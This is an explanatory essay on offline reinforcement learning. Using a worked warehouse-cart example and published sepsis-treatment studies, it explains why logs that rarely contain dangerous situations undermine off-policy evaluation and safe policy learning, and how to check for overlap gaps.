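# Learning safe behavior from logs that rarely contain the dangerous situations

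## What must a log contain before a policy can be judged from it?

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a series of decisions from a fixed record of past decisions, without trying anything itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and error, often over millions of attempts in a simulator, and its early attempts are usually bad. A simulated crash harms no one, but accurate simulators of patients don't exist, and a hospital cannot let an untrained program experiment on real patients. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) justify learning from records instead on the grounds that an organisation can log its normal operations without changing how anyone makes decisions.

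People who do dangerous work avoid danger where they can, so logs of normal operations mostly cover situations where little can go wrong and contain the least data on those where a mistake would be worst. How serious this drawback is for learning depends on what a log must contain before anyone can use it to predict how a new policy would perform.

A *log* is a set of recorded situations, actions and outcomes that the learner cannot add to. A *state* is a description of the situation when a decision is made, an *action* is what the decision-maker then did, and a *reward* is a number that scores the result. Where safety matters, designers often record harm or the breach of a safety limit as a separate number, the *cost*, so that gains elsewhere cannot cancel it out. A *policy* is a rule that gives each action a probability in every state. The *behavior policy* is the rule, human or machine,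 that chose the actions in the log, and the *target policy* is the rule someone wants to evaluate or learn. *Off-policy evaluation* uses data produced by another policy to estimate how well a target policy would do.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, apply these terms to sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Their log covers 19,275 intensive-care patients. The state summarises 47 measurements and personal details, refreshed every four hours. The action is one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The reward is zero until the end of the record, when it is positive if the patient survived and negative if the patient died. The behavior policy is how the doctors treated patients, and the target policy is a treatment rule that a program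 learned from the log and no doctor has followed.

### A cart on a ramp

In an invented example small enough to check by hand, a warehouse cart has to get down a ramp, either slowly or fast. Going fast is worth more, but some fast carts slide to an edge, where an operator always presses stop. The log contains 10,000 runs.

| Speed on the ramp | What followed | Runs | Reward per run |
|---|---|---|---|
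| Slow | Cart arrives | 9,800 | 1 |
| Fast | Cart arrives | 180 | 2 |
| Fast | Cart slides to the edge, operator presses stop | 20 | 0 |
| Fast | Cart slides to the edge and carries on | 0 | 2, or −100 after a fall |

The last row is a problem because the probability p that a cart would fall if it carried on from the edge is unknown. If it didn't fall, it would arrive and earn 2. The company will deploy the cart without the operator.

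The behavior policy here is the cart's present controller and the operator together. At the top of the ramp, the cart goes slowly with probability 0.98 and fast with probability 0.02. At the edge, it stops with probability 1. We assume the choice of speed did not depend on the load, the floor or anything else that affects the outcome. A cost function that counted falls would be 0 in all 10,000 runs.

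### Overlap for a single decision

To judge a policy from a log, an analyst needs records of what that policy would do. For one decision the exact condition, called *overlap*, is that whenever the target policy gives an action a probability above zero in some state, the behavior policy does too. With π for the target policy, b for the behavior policy, a for an action and s for a state:

π(a | s) > 0 implies b(a | s) > 0.

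Machine-learning researchers also speak of coverage or full support. Epidemiologists, who compare treatments in patient records, say *positivity*.

The condition applies in only one direction. The behavior policy may take actions the target policy never would, and the records of those actions are simply not useful for judging the target. The condition also depends on both policies, so it makes little sense to ask whether a log "has overlap" without naming a target. The cart's log is excellent for judging a policy that always goes slowly, but it can't be used to judge one that keeps going at the edge.

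The more policies a log is used to compare, the more actions it must cover. An epidemiologist who wants the average effect of a drug compares two policies, treating everyone and treating no one, so every kind of patient must have had some chance of each treatment. A learner that searches all possible policies by reweighting past records needs every action to have had some chance in every state. Otherwise it can "fail catastrophically", according to *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020), which studies one-step decisions. A learner that marks down poorly recorded options, a strategy known as pessimism, can manage with less coverage. High-stakes logs tend to lack full coverage for good reason. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) points out that trying every action at random can be unethical or too expensive, so a responsible operator will want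 to give some actions probability zero.

### Weighting the records

When overlap holds, an analyst can use the log to evaluate the target policy by counting some runs more heavily than others. The *importance weight* of a run is the target policy's probability of the logged actions divided by the behavior policy's. Multiplying each run's total reward by its weight and averaging over all the runs gives an estimate of the target policy's expected total reward that is correct on average.

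Suppose that a policy always goes fast and that, for now, the operator stays at the edge. The policy goes fast with probability 1, and the behavior policy did so with probability 0.02, so each of the 200 fast runs gets a weight of 1/0.02 = 50. Each slow run gets a weight of 0/0.98 = 0. The weighted rewards total 50 × (180 × 2 + 20 × 0) = 18,000, or 1.8 per run over 10,000 runs, compared with 1 per run for going slowly.

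That 1.8 rests on far fewer than 10,000 runs. The usual measure of how many is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted records that would be about as informative as the weighted ones:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For the cart this is (200 × 50)² / (200 × 50²) = 200, as expected, since 200 runs have equal weight and the others have zero weight. The formula is an approximation, and *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) sets out the several assumptions behind it, starting from a derivation that Kong left unfinished in 1992. Because the formula uses only the weights, it gives 200 whether the analyst wants the average reward or the frequency of some rare accident, even though only 20 of those 200 runs came near the edge.

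Now remove the operator, as the company intends, and let the cart carry on. The 20 runs that reached the edge all contain a stop, which the new policy would never choose, so their weight drops from 50 to 0. The 180 clean runs keep theirs. The estimate is still 1.8, because the stopped runs had earned nothing anyway, and the effective sample size is 180. Both figures look healthy. The true value of the policy is

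1.8 + 0.1 × [(1 − p) × 2 − p × 100] = 1.8 + 0.1 × (2 − 102p),

and the log contains no information about the second term. If half the carts at the edge fell, the policy would lose 3.1 per run.

Khan and colleagues split the value of any one-step policy into a part from the region where its actions overlap with those in the log, which the data determine, and a part from the region without overlap, which the data do not. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) states that, for one decision, the weighted estimate is off by the expected reward of the unsupported actions, meaning those the logging policy never takes. Leaving those actions out amounts to scoring them zero, which is too high for an action that might end in a fall.

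The cart's estimate gets worse if the analyst divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs, as analysts often do to steady the result when weights vary widely. The estimate becomes 18,000/9,000 = 2, the reward of a fast run that never slides. This in effect discards every run that reached the edge, and a run reaches the edge only by going fast. The difficulty is general to gaps that open after the first decision. An analyst can deal with a gap present at the start by reweighting on what was known then. But a later gap depends on earlier actions, and selecting records by the results of those actions can introduce bias, as *Propensity score weighting across counterfactual worlds* (2025) explains for patients followed over time.

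### Gaps that more data would fill, and gaps it would not

A *structural violation* is an overlap failure in which an action or situation could never have entered the log, however long it ran. Carrying on at the edge is an example, because if the warehouse logged a million runs, about 2,000 carts would reach the edge and the operator would stop all of them. A *practical violation* is an overlap failure in which an action or situation was possible but is rare or absent in the data at hand. If the warehouse had logged only 50 runs, there would be a 36 percent chance that none of them was fast, but logging more runs would fix that. In medicine, structural violations typically come from contraindications and practical violations from small samples, according to *Core concepts in pharmacoepidemiology* (2021).

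Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, use the words deterministic and stochastic for this distinction. Records of the entire population would still not give the answer under a deterministic violation, but they would under a stochastic one, where the sample happens to lack the needed records. Doctors occasionally give penicillin by mistake to a patient with a known allergy, so the probability is above zero, but Zivich and colleagues still count the gap as structural. Their formal condition requires a probability of at least some small number ε, and someone has to choose that number. Even a probability above ε can cause problems. *Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025) separately lists "near" violations, where nothing is strictly missing but the probability is so low that estimates lose precision and may become unstable.

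Counts alone cannot show whether a gap in the log is structural or due to chance. Zivich and colleagues construct a sample in which all 15 people of one type took a treatment. Perhaps people of that type can never go without it, or perhaps 1 in 100 does and the sample missed them. In the second case, a group of 15 would have an 86 percent chance of containing nobody untreated, so the gap would be the ordinary result, not the bad luck they call it. Similarly, an operator who let one cart in twenty go would still have a 36 percent chance of stopping it on all of twenty visits to the edge. Whether the gap is structural depends on how the operator works, which the log does not record.

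Practical and structural violations need different remedies. More runs can fix a practical violation, and so can a statistical model that fills in a state with few records from similar states, if they really are similar. For a structural violation, the analyst has to change the question, accept a range instead of a single estimate, or rely on a model's extrapolation where there are no records to check it against.

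More runs also help less when the state is detailed. If the log gave the dampness of the ramp to many decimal places, almost no two runs would share a state, and Zivich and colleagues note that a larger sample does not solve this for a continuous measurement. A description that is too coarse can hide gaps in the log. Suppose, against the assumption made above, that all 200 fast runs took place on dry days and the log did not mention the weather. Overlap at the top of the ramp would look fine, and a search of the log for gaps before training would not reveal that it held no fast runs on a wet ramp.

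### When one decision follows another

Most policies of interest make many decisions per run, so the importance weight is a product of one ratio per decision. As the number of decisions grows, this product can quickly become very large or close to zero.

Suppose the warehouse has two ramps in a row and the controller picks a speed afresh at each. It goes fast on both in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of runs, so a log of 10,000 runs would contain about 4 that match an always-fast policy, each with a weight of 2,500. With three ramps, the expected number of matching runs falls to 0.08, and about twelve logs in thirteen would contain none. To get the 200 matching runs expected with one ramp, the warehouse would have to log 500,000 runs for two ramps and 25 million for three. The overlap condition still holds at each ramp because the controller always has some chance of going fast. But adding ramps makes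 matching runs so rare that the condition is violated in practice.

*Overlap-weighted orthogonal meta-learner for treatment effect estimation over time* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same exponential decline for sequences of medical treatments. In Jiang and Xie's bound, if the ratio at a single decision can be as large as C, the weight over H decisions can be as large as C to the power H, and so, up to other factors, can the number of runs that guarantees a given accuracy. Researchers call this the curse of horizon. Only target policies very close to the behavior policy escape it. Even a policy that keeps 70 percent of the effective sample at each decision keeps only about 1 percent after thirteen decisions, if the decisions are independent. Thirteen is the average length of a patient's record in the sepsis data that Gottesman and colleagues used.

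In hospital data, effective sample size fell when the same patients' records were divided into more decisions. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, divided the records of 18,377 intensive-care stays into steps of eight, four, two or one hour. In their main comparison, on a validation set of roughly 2,750 stays, candidate policies reached effective sample sizes above 350 with eight-hour steps and at most about 80 with one-hour steps. Sun and Tang also limited the largest weights and mixed a tenth of the doctors' estimated behavior into every policy, two measures that raise effective sample size. The pattern is only a tendency, since one policy of a different design reached 160 on the test set with one-hour steps.

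Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, report a more extreme case. In their system, a language model proposes doses and a separately trained model of outcomes picks among them. On 500 patients kept out of training, the effective sample size was 1.9, and a single patient carried two thirds of the weight. Even a model that merely imitated the doctors had an effective sample size of about 2, so a policy need not depart far from their practice for this to happen. Pei and colleagues estimate that their policy beats the doctors by 0.214, on a scale where death counts −1 and survival +1, with a 95 percent interval from 0.091 to 0.300. That estimate combines a fitted model of outcomes with a weighted correction from the records. Because the correction rests on an effective sample of about two patients,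 most of the support for the estimate has to come from the fitted model, and the interval does not include uncertainty about that model. Pei and colleagues call for a prospective evaluation before any clinical use.

There is a way around the curse, and it relies on a different form of overlap. Importance weighting needs whole runs that match the target policy. Jiang and Xie give an example where this is plainly more than the problem requires: there is one state and two actions, and the behavior policy tosses a coin each time. Any particular sequence of 20 actions turns up in about one run in a million, yet a modest log is enough to learn what each action does. If the state includes everything that bears on what happens next, an analyst can estimate the effect of each action in each state separately and chain the estimates together. The requirement then falls on how frequently states and actions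 occur. Write d_π(s, a) for how often the target policy would be in state s and take action a, and d_log(s, a) for how often that pair occurs in the log. Overlap for sequences holds if there is some finite number C such that

d_π(s, a) / d_log(s, a) ≤ C for every state s and action a,

where a pair that neither policy ever produces counts as 0. In the coin-tossing example C is at most 2, whatever the length of the run. In the warehouse with three ramps, the controller takes the third ramp fast in about 2 percent of the runs that reach it, however the cart took the first two, so the ratio there stays in the region of 50 where the importance weight climbs to 125,000. The saving depends on the state being complete. If two fast descents heat the brakes and the log does not include brake temperature, then a fast third ramp after two slow ones is poor evidence about a fast third ramp after two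 fast ones.

The ratio also accounts for a gap that a check of the recorded states would miss. The log contains the edge state 20 times, but one action is never taken there. Gottesman and colleagues found this kind of gap in the sepsis data. The log included very sick patients but none who had gone untreated, and the policies their program learned tended to recommend minimal treatment for those patients. A cart that continues past the edge enters states that no run ever reached, tilting with one wheel over the drop. The log has no rows for these states, so an analyst cannot use it to spot a missing action there or to see what the cart's sensors would register. In both cases the log frequency in the denominator is zero while the target policy's frequency in the numerator is not. C is therefore infinite for this cart whether there is one ramp or three, and chaining the steps together does not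 lower it.

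## Why does a learner misjudge dangers it has never seen?

A learning program has to estimate the value of every action it compares, including actions that are not in its log. The cart's log has no example of carrying on at the edge of the ramp, so the program's estimate for that action could be any value. Common learning methods choose the actions with the highest estimates, so they tend to choose the ones they have overrated.

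### Two warehouses, one log

Two warehouses could have the same cart, controller and operator but different edges. In one, the edge is a painted line on a level floor, so a cart that kept going would never fall (p = 0). In the other, the edge is the lip of a loading dock, so a cart that kept going would always fall (p = 1). The log records speeds, stops and rewards, but not what lies beyond the edge.

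Suppose that one fast cart in ten slides to the edge in both warehouses. A run then ends in a slow arrival with probability 0.98, in a fast arrival with probability 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018, or in a slide and a stop with probability 0.02 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.002. The probability of the 10,000 logged runs, in the order in which they happened, is

0.98^9,800 × 0.018^180 × 0.002^20

in both warehouses. The number p does not appear, because it would enter only through a run in which a cart carried on, and the operator allows none.

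An algorithm works from the log and perhaps some random numbers, so it has the same chance of recommending a given policy in either warehouse. Going slowly is worth 1 in both. Going fast and carrying on is worth 2 at the painted line and 2 − 10.2 = −8.2 at the dock. If the algorithm recommends going fast with probability q, it falls short of the better choice by an average of 1 − q at the painted line and 9.2q at the dock. No value of q brings both figures below 0.9. A longer log of the same kind doesn't help, since an analyst who first considers the two warehouses equally likely will still do so after a million runs.

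A cart with its own brake could also go fast and stop at the edge, which is worth 1.8 in both warehouses. But the log still could not show whether braking was necessary.

Statisticians say that such a log does not *identify* p. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) likewise describes non-identifiability as two parameter values producing the same distribution of data. In one of its examples, the behavior policy never visits a certain state, so the log contains no information about the reward there. According to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), no algorithm can therefore reliably improve on the behavior policy in a region that the log doesn't cover. The missing information has to come from outside the log, for instance from someone who measures the drop. Even a rough upper limit on p would help.

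A learner can fail in this way even when the log covers an excellent policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) gives an example with three states. From the start, going left leads to a state where every action earns 1. Going right leads to a state where one action earns 1 and the other earns 0, and the learner doesn't know which is which. The log covers both moves from the start and every action on the left, but no action on the right. The best action earns 1 in either state, so a learner that compares states by their best attainable reward rates them equally and may go right, where it can't tell which action to take. It can make this mistake "even with infinite data", although the log contains all it needs to go left and earn 1 every time. *Hybrid RL* (2022) uses the same example to argue for letting a learner collect some data of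 its own, since trying one action on the right would reveal which one earns 1.

### How a guess becomes a preference

The simplest learner compares the average logged reward for each speed, 1.8 for fast and 1 for slow, and recommends going fast. Without the operator, that policy is worth 2 − 10.2p, which is less than 1 whenever p is above about 0.098.

*Value learning*, a widely used family of methods, treats the edge as a decision of its own. It gives each action in each state a value Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from taking that action and choosing as well as possible afterwards. For every logged step from a state s to a next state s′ with reward r, the program moves Q(s, a) towards

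r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

which is the reward just received plus the value of the best-looking action in the next state. With "stop" and "carry on" as the two actions at the edge, the cart's log produces the following calculation:

1. The program starts with an arbitrary guess for every action. Call its guess for carrying on g.
2. The slow runs bring the value of going slowly to 1, and the 20 stops bring the value of stopping to 0.
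3. No logged run carries on, so g never changes.
4. The program values the edge at the better of the two actions there, max(0, g).
5. It copies that figure back to the top of the ramp, where the value of going fast becomes 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × max(0, g).

| Guess g for carrying on | Choice at the edge | Learned value of going fast | True value without the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | Stop | 1.8 | 1.8, if the cart has a brake |
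| 2 | Carry on | 2.0 | 2 − 10.2p |
| 10 | Carry on | 2.8 | 2 − 10.2p |

The program loses at most 0.2 per run here when its guess for an action is too low, because it picks the other action. A guess that is too high determines what the cart does at the edge and also makes the choice that leads there look better.

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) use the term *extrapolation error* for when a program gives unrealistic values to combinations of state and action that it has not seen. They prove that, when the program keeps its values in a table, learning from a fixed log converges to the correct solution of an altered problem, in which any combination missing from the log ends the run at once and gives a reward equal to the program's initial guess of its value.

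Large problems need a neural network instead of a table, and a network estimates the value of unfamiliar situations from similar ones in its data. Every fast cart that carried on down the clear part of the ramp arrived and earned 2, so a network could easily give carrying on at the edge a value near 2 as well. It would then value going fast at 2.0, which is the true value if p is 0. This amounts to assuming the painted line, and the log has no data that would correct the estimate.

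A program can overestimate the value of its choices even when its extrapolation errors are not biased upward. Suppose it compares 25 equally good treatments and its errors are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. The highest of the 25 estimates will still be too high by about two standard deviations, on average, and the program uses that estimate to update the value of the decision before it. If each earlier decision adds its own errors, the overestimate grows at every step. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that overestimation can even be useful in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the program tries the overrated action, sees the disappointing result and corrects the value. A program that learns only from a log can't try the action, so it never gets that correction.

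Fujimoto and colleagues tested DDPG, then a standard algorithm, on a simulated hopping robot. In one experiment, two programs learned simultaneously from the same data, but only one controlled the robot. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, the log held a million steps by a trained expert. The program soon switched to actions unlike the expert's, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. Of the logs they tried, this one is closest to a careful operator's, because it contains good behavior throughout and little evidence of what other actions lead to. DDPG has no safeguard against unlogged actions. To add one, they propose batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which considers only actions similar to those in the log.

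### How rescues hide danger

The cart's log does include visits to the edge, but they make going there look only slightly worse than a slow run. In all 20 visits, the operator stops the cart before it falls, and the record ends with a reward of 0. A slow run earns 1, whereas a fall would score −100.

This matters most for an *infeasible state*, one that breaks no safety limit yet but from which every course of action soon will. A cart tilting with one wheel over the dock has not fallen, so its cost is still 0, but no brake can save it. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) gives a formal test. Let h(s) be a number that is above 0 when state s breaks the limit. For each policy, find the worst h that it would meet from s onwards, and then take the policy for which this worst value is lowest:

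V*(s) = min over policies of max over times t of h(s_t), starting from s.

If V*(s) is 0 or less, some policy starting from s stays within the limit forever, so s is feasible. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024) calls the set of all such states the largest feasible region. The deceptive states lie outside this region even though their own h is 0 or less.

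Feasibility depends on both the state and the available actions. At the dock, with the same floor and sensor readings, the edge is feasible only for a cart that can stop. Removing the operator can therefore make a feasible state infeasible without changing anything the log records about it.

*FAWAC* (2024) calls an immediate cost of zero "temporary safety" and distinguishes it from persistent safety, which also requires expected future costs to stay within a budget. The cost recorded for a single step can show only temporary safety. Persistent safety is estimated from what happened later in each run, and nothing bad happened in any of the cart's logged runs. An estimate of V* from those 10,000 runs alone would therefore give no basis for classifying any part of the ramp as infeasible.

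*Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* (Dyagilev and Saria, 2015) describes the same problem in hospital risk scores. Developers often train these scores to predict whether a patient will later suffer an adverse event, such as septic shock. If doctors recognise a dangerous set of symptoms and always treat it in time, the event never follows, and the score rates those symptoms as low-risk. When another hospital uses the score to decide whom to treat, its staff may leave those patients untreated. Dyagilev and Saria instead trained a score on judgments of which of two patient states was more severe, because such judgments depend less on the treatment that followed. In simulations, this score was more robust to changes in treatment practice than the usual kinds.

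Automatic stops can mislead a program even when the log marks them as violations. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) used a simulated highway on which a monitor ended each run when the car came too close to another vehicle, and only that last moment had a cost. A program trained on these labels assigned almost no cost to other positions, including some already dangerously close to traffic. To correct this, they used a second model to predict from the run so far whether it would end in a stop, and set each step's cost to the amount by which it raised that prediction. Violations fell roughly fivefold across driving and a robot-arm task.

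The company could apply the idea in its warehouse by giving every stop a penalty of 1. Going fast would then have an expected penalty of 0.1 per run, compared with 0 for going slowly, and the penalties would mark the edge as a place to avoid. The company still would not know p, because needless stops at the painted line and vital stops at the dock would get the same penalty.

This works only if the log records who was in control. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that human takeovers can hide a policy's failures unless the records separate human from autonomous control. Suppose the operator had steadied the sliding carts by hand, and the log recorded only that they arrived. All 200 fast runs would show a reward of 2, and the 20 that needed help would look the same as the rest. The survey counts a run with such help as assisted, even if the robot finishes it alone.

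A learner can identify infeasible states from a log that does contain disasters. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, define a medical dead-end as a condition from which a patient will die whatever treatment follows. They trained a value-learning program with a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else. If the learned values are exact, each is the negative of the patient's probability of death under the best possible treatment from then on, so a dead-end has a value of −1. If a treatment leads to death or a dead-end at least 80 percent of the time, their rule allows a policy to choose it at most 20 percent of the time.

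In sepsis records, Fatemi and colleagues estimate that 12 percent of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, in some cases as early as 24 hours before death. They warn that value learning tends to overestimate, which in their method makes patients look easier to save than they are. The program therefore raises fewer false alarms but misses more real dead-ends. It could at least learn from recorded deaths, whereas the cart's log contains no falls.

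### Minimal treatment for the sickest patients

In 2018 Gottesman and colleagues showed how these problems combine in real medical data. A standard algorithm applied to their sepsis log tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, although the log contained no untreated patients that sick. Doctors treat most such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so aggressive treatment was associated with death in the log. The algorithm therefore rated the untried option above treatments with known poor results.

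A learner can misjudge an unseen danger because its initial guess seems neutral. Suppose 60 percent of a group of very sick patients die despite treatment. If survival scores 100 and death scores −100, treatment averages −20. If the logs contain no untreated patients and the learner's initial guess for no treatment is 0, it will rate withholding treatment as better, even if that would kill nearly everyone.

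Researchers have disagreed about what was missing from the data. In *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021), Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues recount that an earlier team saw the same pattern and blamed a shortage of severe cases. Gottesman and colleagues thought the data included severe cases, but none that had gone untreated. If they are right, the gap is structural in the sense used for the cart, and records from more hospitals would not help because doctors there also treat such patients.

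*Confounding*, in which some factor affects both the treatment and the outcome, can bias a program in the same direction. Sicker patients receive more treatment and die more often, so if the state description leaves out part of how sick they are, treatment appears to cause deaths. The recommendation alone does not show how much of the error comes from confounding and how much from the missing cases.

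Gottesman and colleagues then asked whether off-policy evaluation would expose a bad policy. They split the data 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80 percent of the patients and testing it on the other 3,855. The learned policy always chose a single treatment in each state, so a patient's record had a weight above zero only if the doctors had made the same choice at every step. On average, 25 of the 3,855 records did. The average was only 167 for a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice, which is as close as a single-treatment policy can get to their practice.

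The matching patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals for those who matched the learned policy and 6 for those who matched the most-common-choice policy, compared with 13 for patients in general. This is another effect of the curse of horizon, because long records rarely match a policy at every decision.

A policy of never treating anyone scored best under weighted per-decision importance sampling, a widely used estimator. To evaluate that policy, the estimator uses only the records of patients who received neither fluids nor vasopressors, and those patients were at lower risk to begin with. Their good survival rate therefore became the prediction for everyone. The cart's inflated estimate of 2 arose in the same way, from the fast runs that never slid.

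Weighting is meant to correct such imbalances. If doctors had left even a few very sick patients untreated, those patients would have received large weights and lowered the estimate. But the log contained no such patients, so weighting could not account for them.

Replacing the weights with a fitted model of patients gave a different kind of implausible result. On the study's scale, the doctors' results scored about 30, and saving every patient would score about 50. The model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70, which would mean saving everyone and discharging them in roughly half the usual time.

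An informal check used in earlier studies did not help either. It plots the death rate against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommends. If deaths are lowest where the difference is zero, the policy appears right. Gottesman and colleagues found nearly the same U-shaped curve for the learned policy, for random doses and for no treatment. Most logged doses were small, so the plot mainly showed that patients on higher doses were sicker.

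Arbitrary technical choices also affected the advice. In a separate test, the researchers sorted patients into 100 groups with a program and learned a policy from the groups. When they repeated this with different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26 percent of treatment choices. Some of the differing treatments may have been nearly equal in value, but a doctor would still have received different advice for no medical reason.

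### What later studies found

A learner can also recommend too much treatment. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician, a sepsis policy that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. For one group of fairly stable patients, doctors most often gave a small volume of fluid and no vasopressor. Of the patients treated that way, 148 survived and 13 died. The policy instead recommended a large volume of fluid and a vasopressor, which doctors had given to only six patients, all of whom survived.

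Six survivors are weak evidence. If the true survival rate under the rare treatment were 80 percent, well below the 92 percent seen with the common one, six patients would still all survive about a quarter of the time. The AI Clinician's designers had excluded actions taken fewer than five times in a given state, so six uses were just enough to keep this one. Ji and colleagues then looked at the 100 states where doctors most rarely chose the treatment the policy recommended. In 99 of them, doctors usually gave no vasopressor, but the policy recommended one in 87.

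The designers' preparation of the records made the model even more optimistic. They cut long records off after 20 four-hour steps and attached the patient's eventual survival or death at that point, as if the stay had ended there. The model therefore learned that a stay could end suddenly even for a patient in critical condition. Doctors normally wean patients off vasopressors before discharge, but among simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8 percent ended with the patient still on one, compared with 4.9 percent of the real ones.

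Other programs recommended more treatment for the sickest patients. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*, trained programs that consistently recommended vasopressors for patients near death, whereas doctors gave them about 40 percent of the time. Some of the difference may reflect families' decisions to end treatment, which the data did not include. The programs had nine treatment options instead of 25, made hourly decisions and used a different reward. Since similar records led to minimal treatment under one design and more treatment under another, the records alone probably do not determine what a program recommends. Nanayakkara and colleagues also found that their models became more uncertain as patients deteriorated, which they attribute partly to the rarity of such states in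 the data.

More recently, researchers have tried to keep the learner away from untried treatments. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) requires that a program not assign values to actions absent from the data, and points to a version of BCQ for this purpose. Sun and Tang also used BCQ, to rule out any treatment that doctors were unlikely to give in the same state. The policies they selected still differed substantially from the doctors' practice.

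These restrictions did not remove the evaluation problem. Sun and Tang score survival as 100 and death as 0, so a policy's estimated value is roughly its survival percentage. The doctors scored 94.09. Candidate policies with small effective sample sizes scored close to 100, and scores fell as effective sample size rose. With a death rate of 5.9 percent, ten typical patients would all survive more than half the time, so a near-perfect score from a handful of patients is weak evidence that a policy is good. One policy that reached the final test scored 96.88, higher than the doctors, with an effective sample size of 2.19.

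Larger datasets have not solved this problem. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, reports an effective sample size of 93.6 among 44,894 patients, or about 0.2 percent. Two estimates that should have agreed to within 0.02 differed by 0.055. They agreed to within 0.007 only when the study used a reward adjusted for confounding.

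Pei and colleagues show that a policy's estimated value can depend heavily on the evaluation method. On their scale from −1 to +1, the estimates from a fitted model of outcomes were 0.646 for one value-learning policy and 0.567 for the doctors. Adding a weighted correction from the patients' records changed these to −0.517 and 0.667. The estimate for random treatment went from 0.395 to −1.498, which is outside the possible range. The corrected estimates for both policies had very wide intervals, so the records could not confirm the fitted model's estimates, but they did not show that the model was wrong either.

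The same study compared two ways of using a single set of learned values. One policy always took the highest-valued of the 25 treatments. The other drew eight suggestions from a model trained to imitate doctors and took the best, favoring suggestions whose value estimates agreed. The two policies scored about equally under the fitted model of outcomes. But at 91.8 percent of decisions, the first policy's probability of giving the logged treatment differed from the doctors' by more than a factor of 20. The second policy's differed by that much at 47 to 48 percent of decisions.

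## How can gaps in a log be found before training?

An analyst can look for gaps in a log before training because overlap depends only on which actions people took in which situations, not on the outcomes. Epidemiologists developed most of the methods, but many researchers skip the check. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* (Smit, Krijthe and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 79 studies that estimated the effects of repeated treatment decisions. Of these, 54 (68 percent) never mentioned positivity (overlap), five mentioned it without checking it, and 20 reported a check. All 20 were among the 42 studies that used *inverse probability weighting*, which weights each patient by 1 divided by the estimated probability of the treatment they received. None of the 31 reinforcement-learning studies reported a check, and they were also more likely to leave causal assumptions in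 general unmentioned.

Smit and colleagues found that nine of the 26 reinforcement-learning studies on real patients evaluated their policies only by plotting death rates against the difference between recommended and actual doses. Gottesman and colleagues had earlier made this kind of plot and found nearly the same curve for a learned policy as for random doses. Smit and colleagues could count only what papers reported, so some researchers may have run checks without writing about them.

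Epidemiologists usually decide in advance which treatments to compare, but nobody knows before training what a learned policy will do, so it isn't obvious which actions the log has to cover. The cautious choice is to check whether the log covers every action the policy will be allowed to take in every state. An analyst can also check coverage for a simple rule that the policy may come to resemble, such as always going fast, and then repeat the check on the learned policy before deployment.

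### Counts, probabilities and weights

The simplest check is a *cross-tabulation*, a table with a row for each kind of situation, a column for each action and a count in every cell. In the cart's table, the row for the edge has 20 under "stop" and 0 under "carry on". The gap is obvious only if the analyst includes a column for every possible action, because software that builds its columns from the log would leave out any action that nobody took. The zero also doesn't show whether the gap is structural or due to chance.

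Porter (2011) notes in *The Relative Performance of Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimators* that such tables soon become unwieldy when a situation has many variables or continuous ones. Even splitting each of the 47 items in the sepsis log into just high and low would produce a table with about 140 trillion rows for 19,275 patients. Almost all of the rows would be empty, and the dangerous gaps would be hard to tell from the trivial ones.

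With many variables, analysts instead fit a model to estimate each action's probability from the state. They plot these probabilities separately for treated and untreated patients and look for ranges where one group has hardly anyone. *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization* gives an example from patients tested for respiratory viruses, some of whom also had blood tests for other problems. For one marker of heart strain, 626 episodes of care had an estimated probability below 0.01 of including the blood test. Only three of them included it, so an estimate for all 626 would have to rest on those three results.

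A log can have gaps even when all the estimated probabilities are well away from 0 and 1. *Does midterm reinforcement improve compliance with farm-specific cow-comfort recommendations?* reports that, in a trial of advice to Kenyan dairy farmers, each farm's estimated probability of closely following the advice was between 0.101 and 0.720. But it adds that checking overlap also requires comparing the farms that complied with those that did not, since all the high probabilities might belong to one group.

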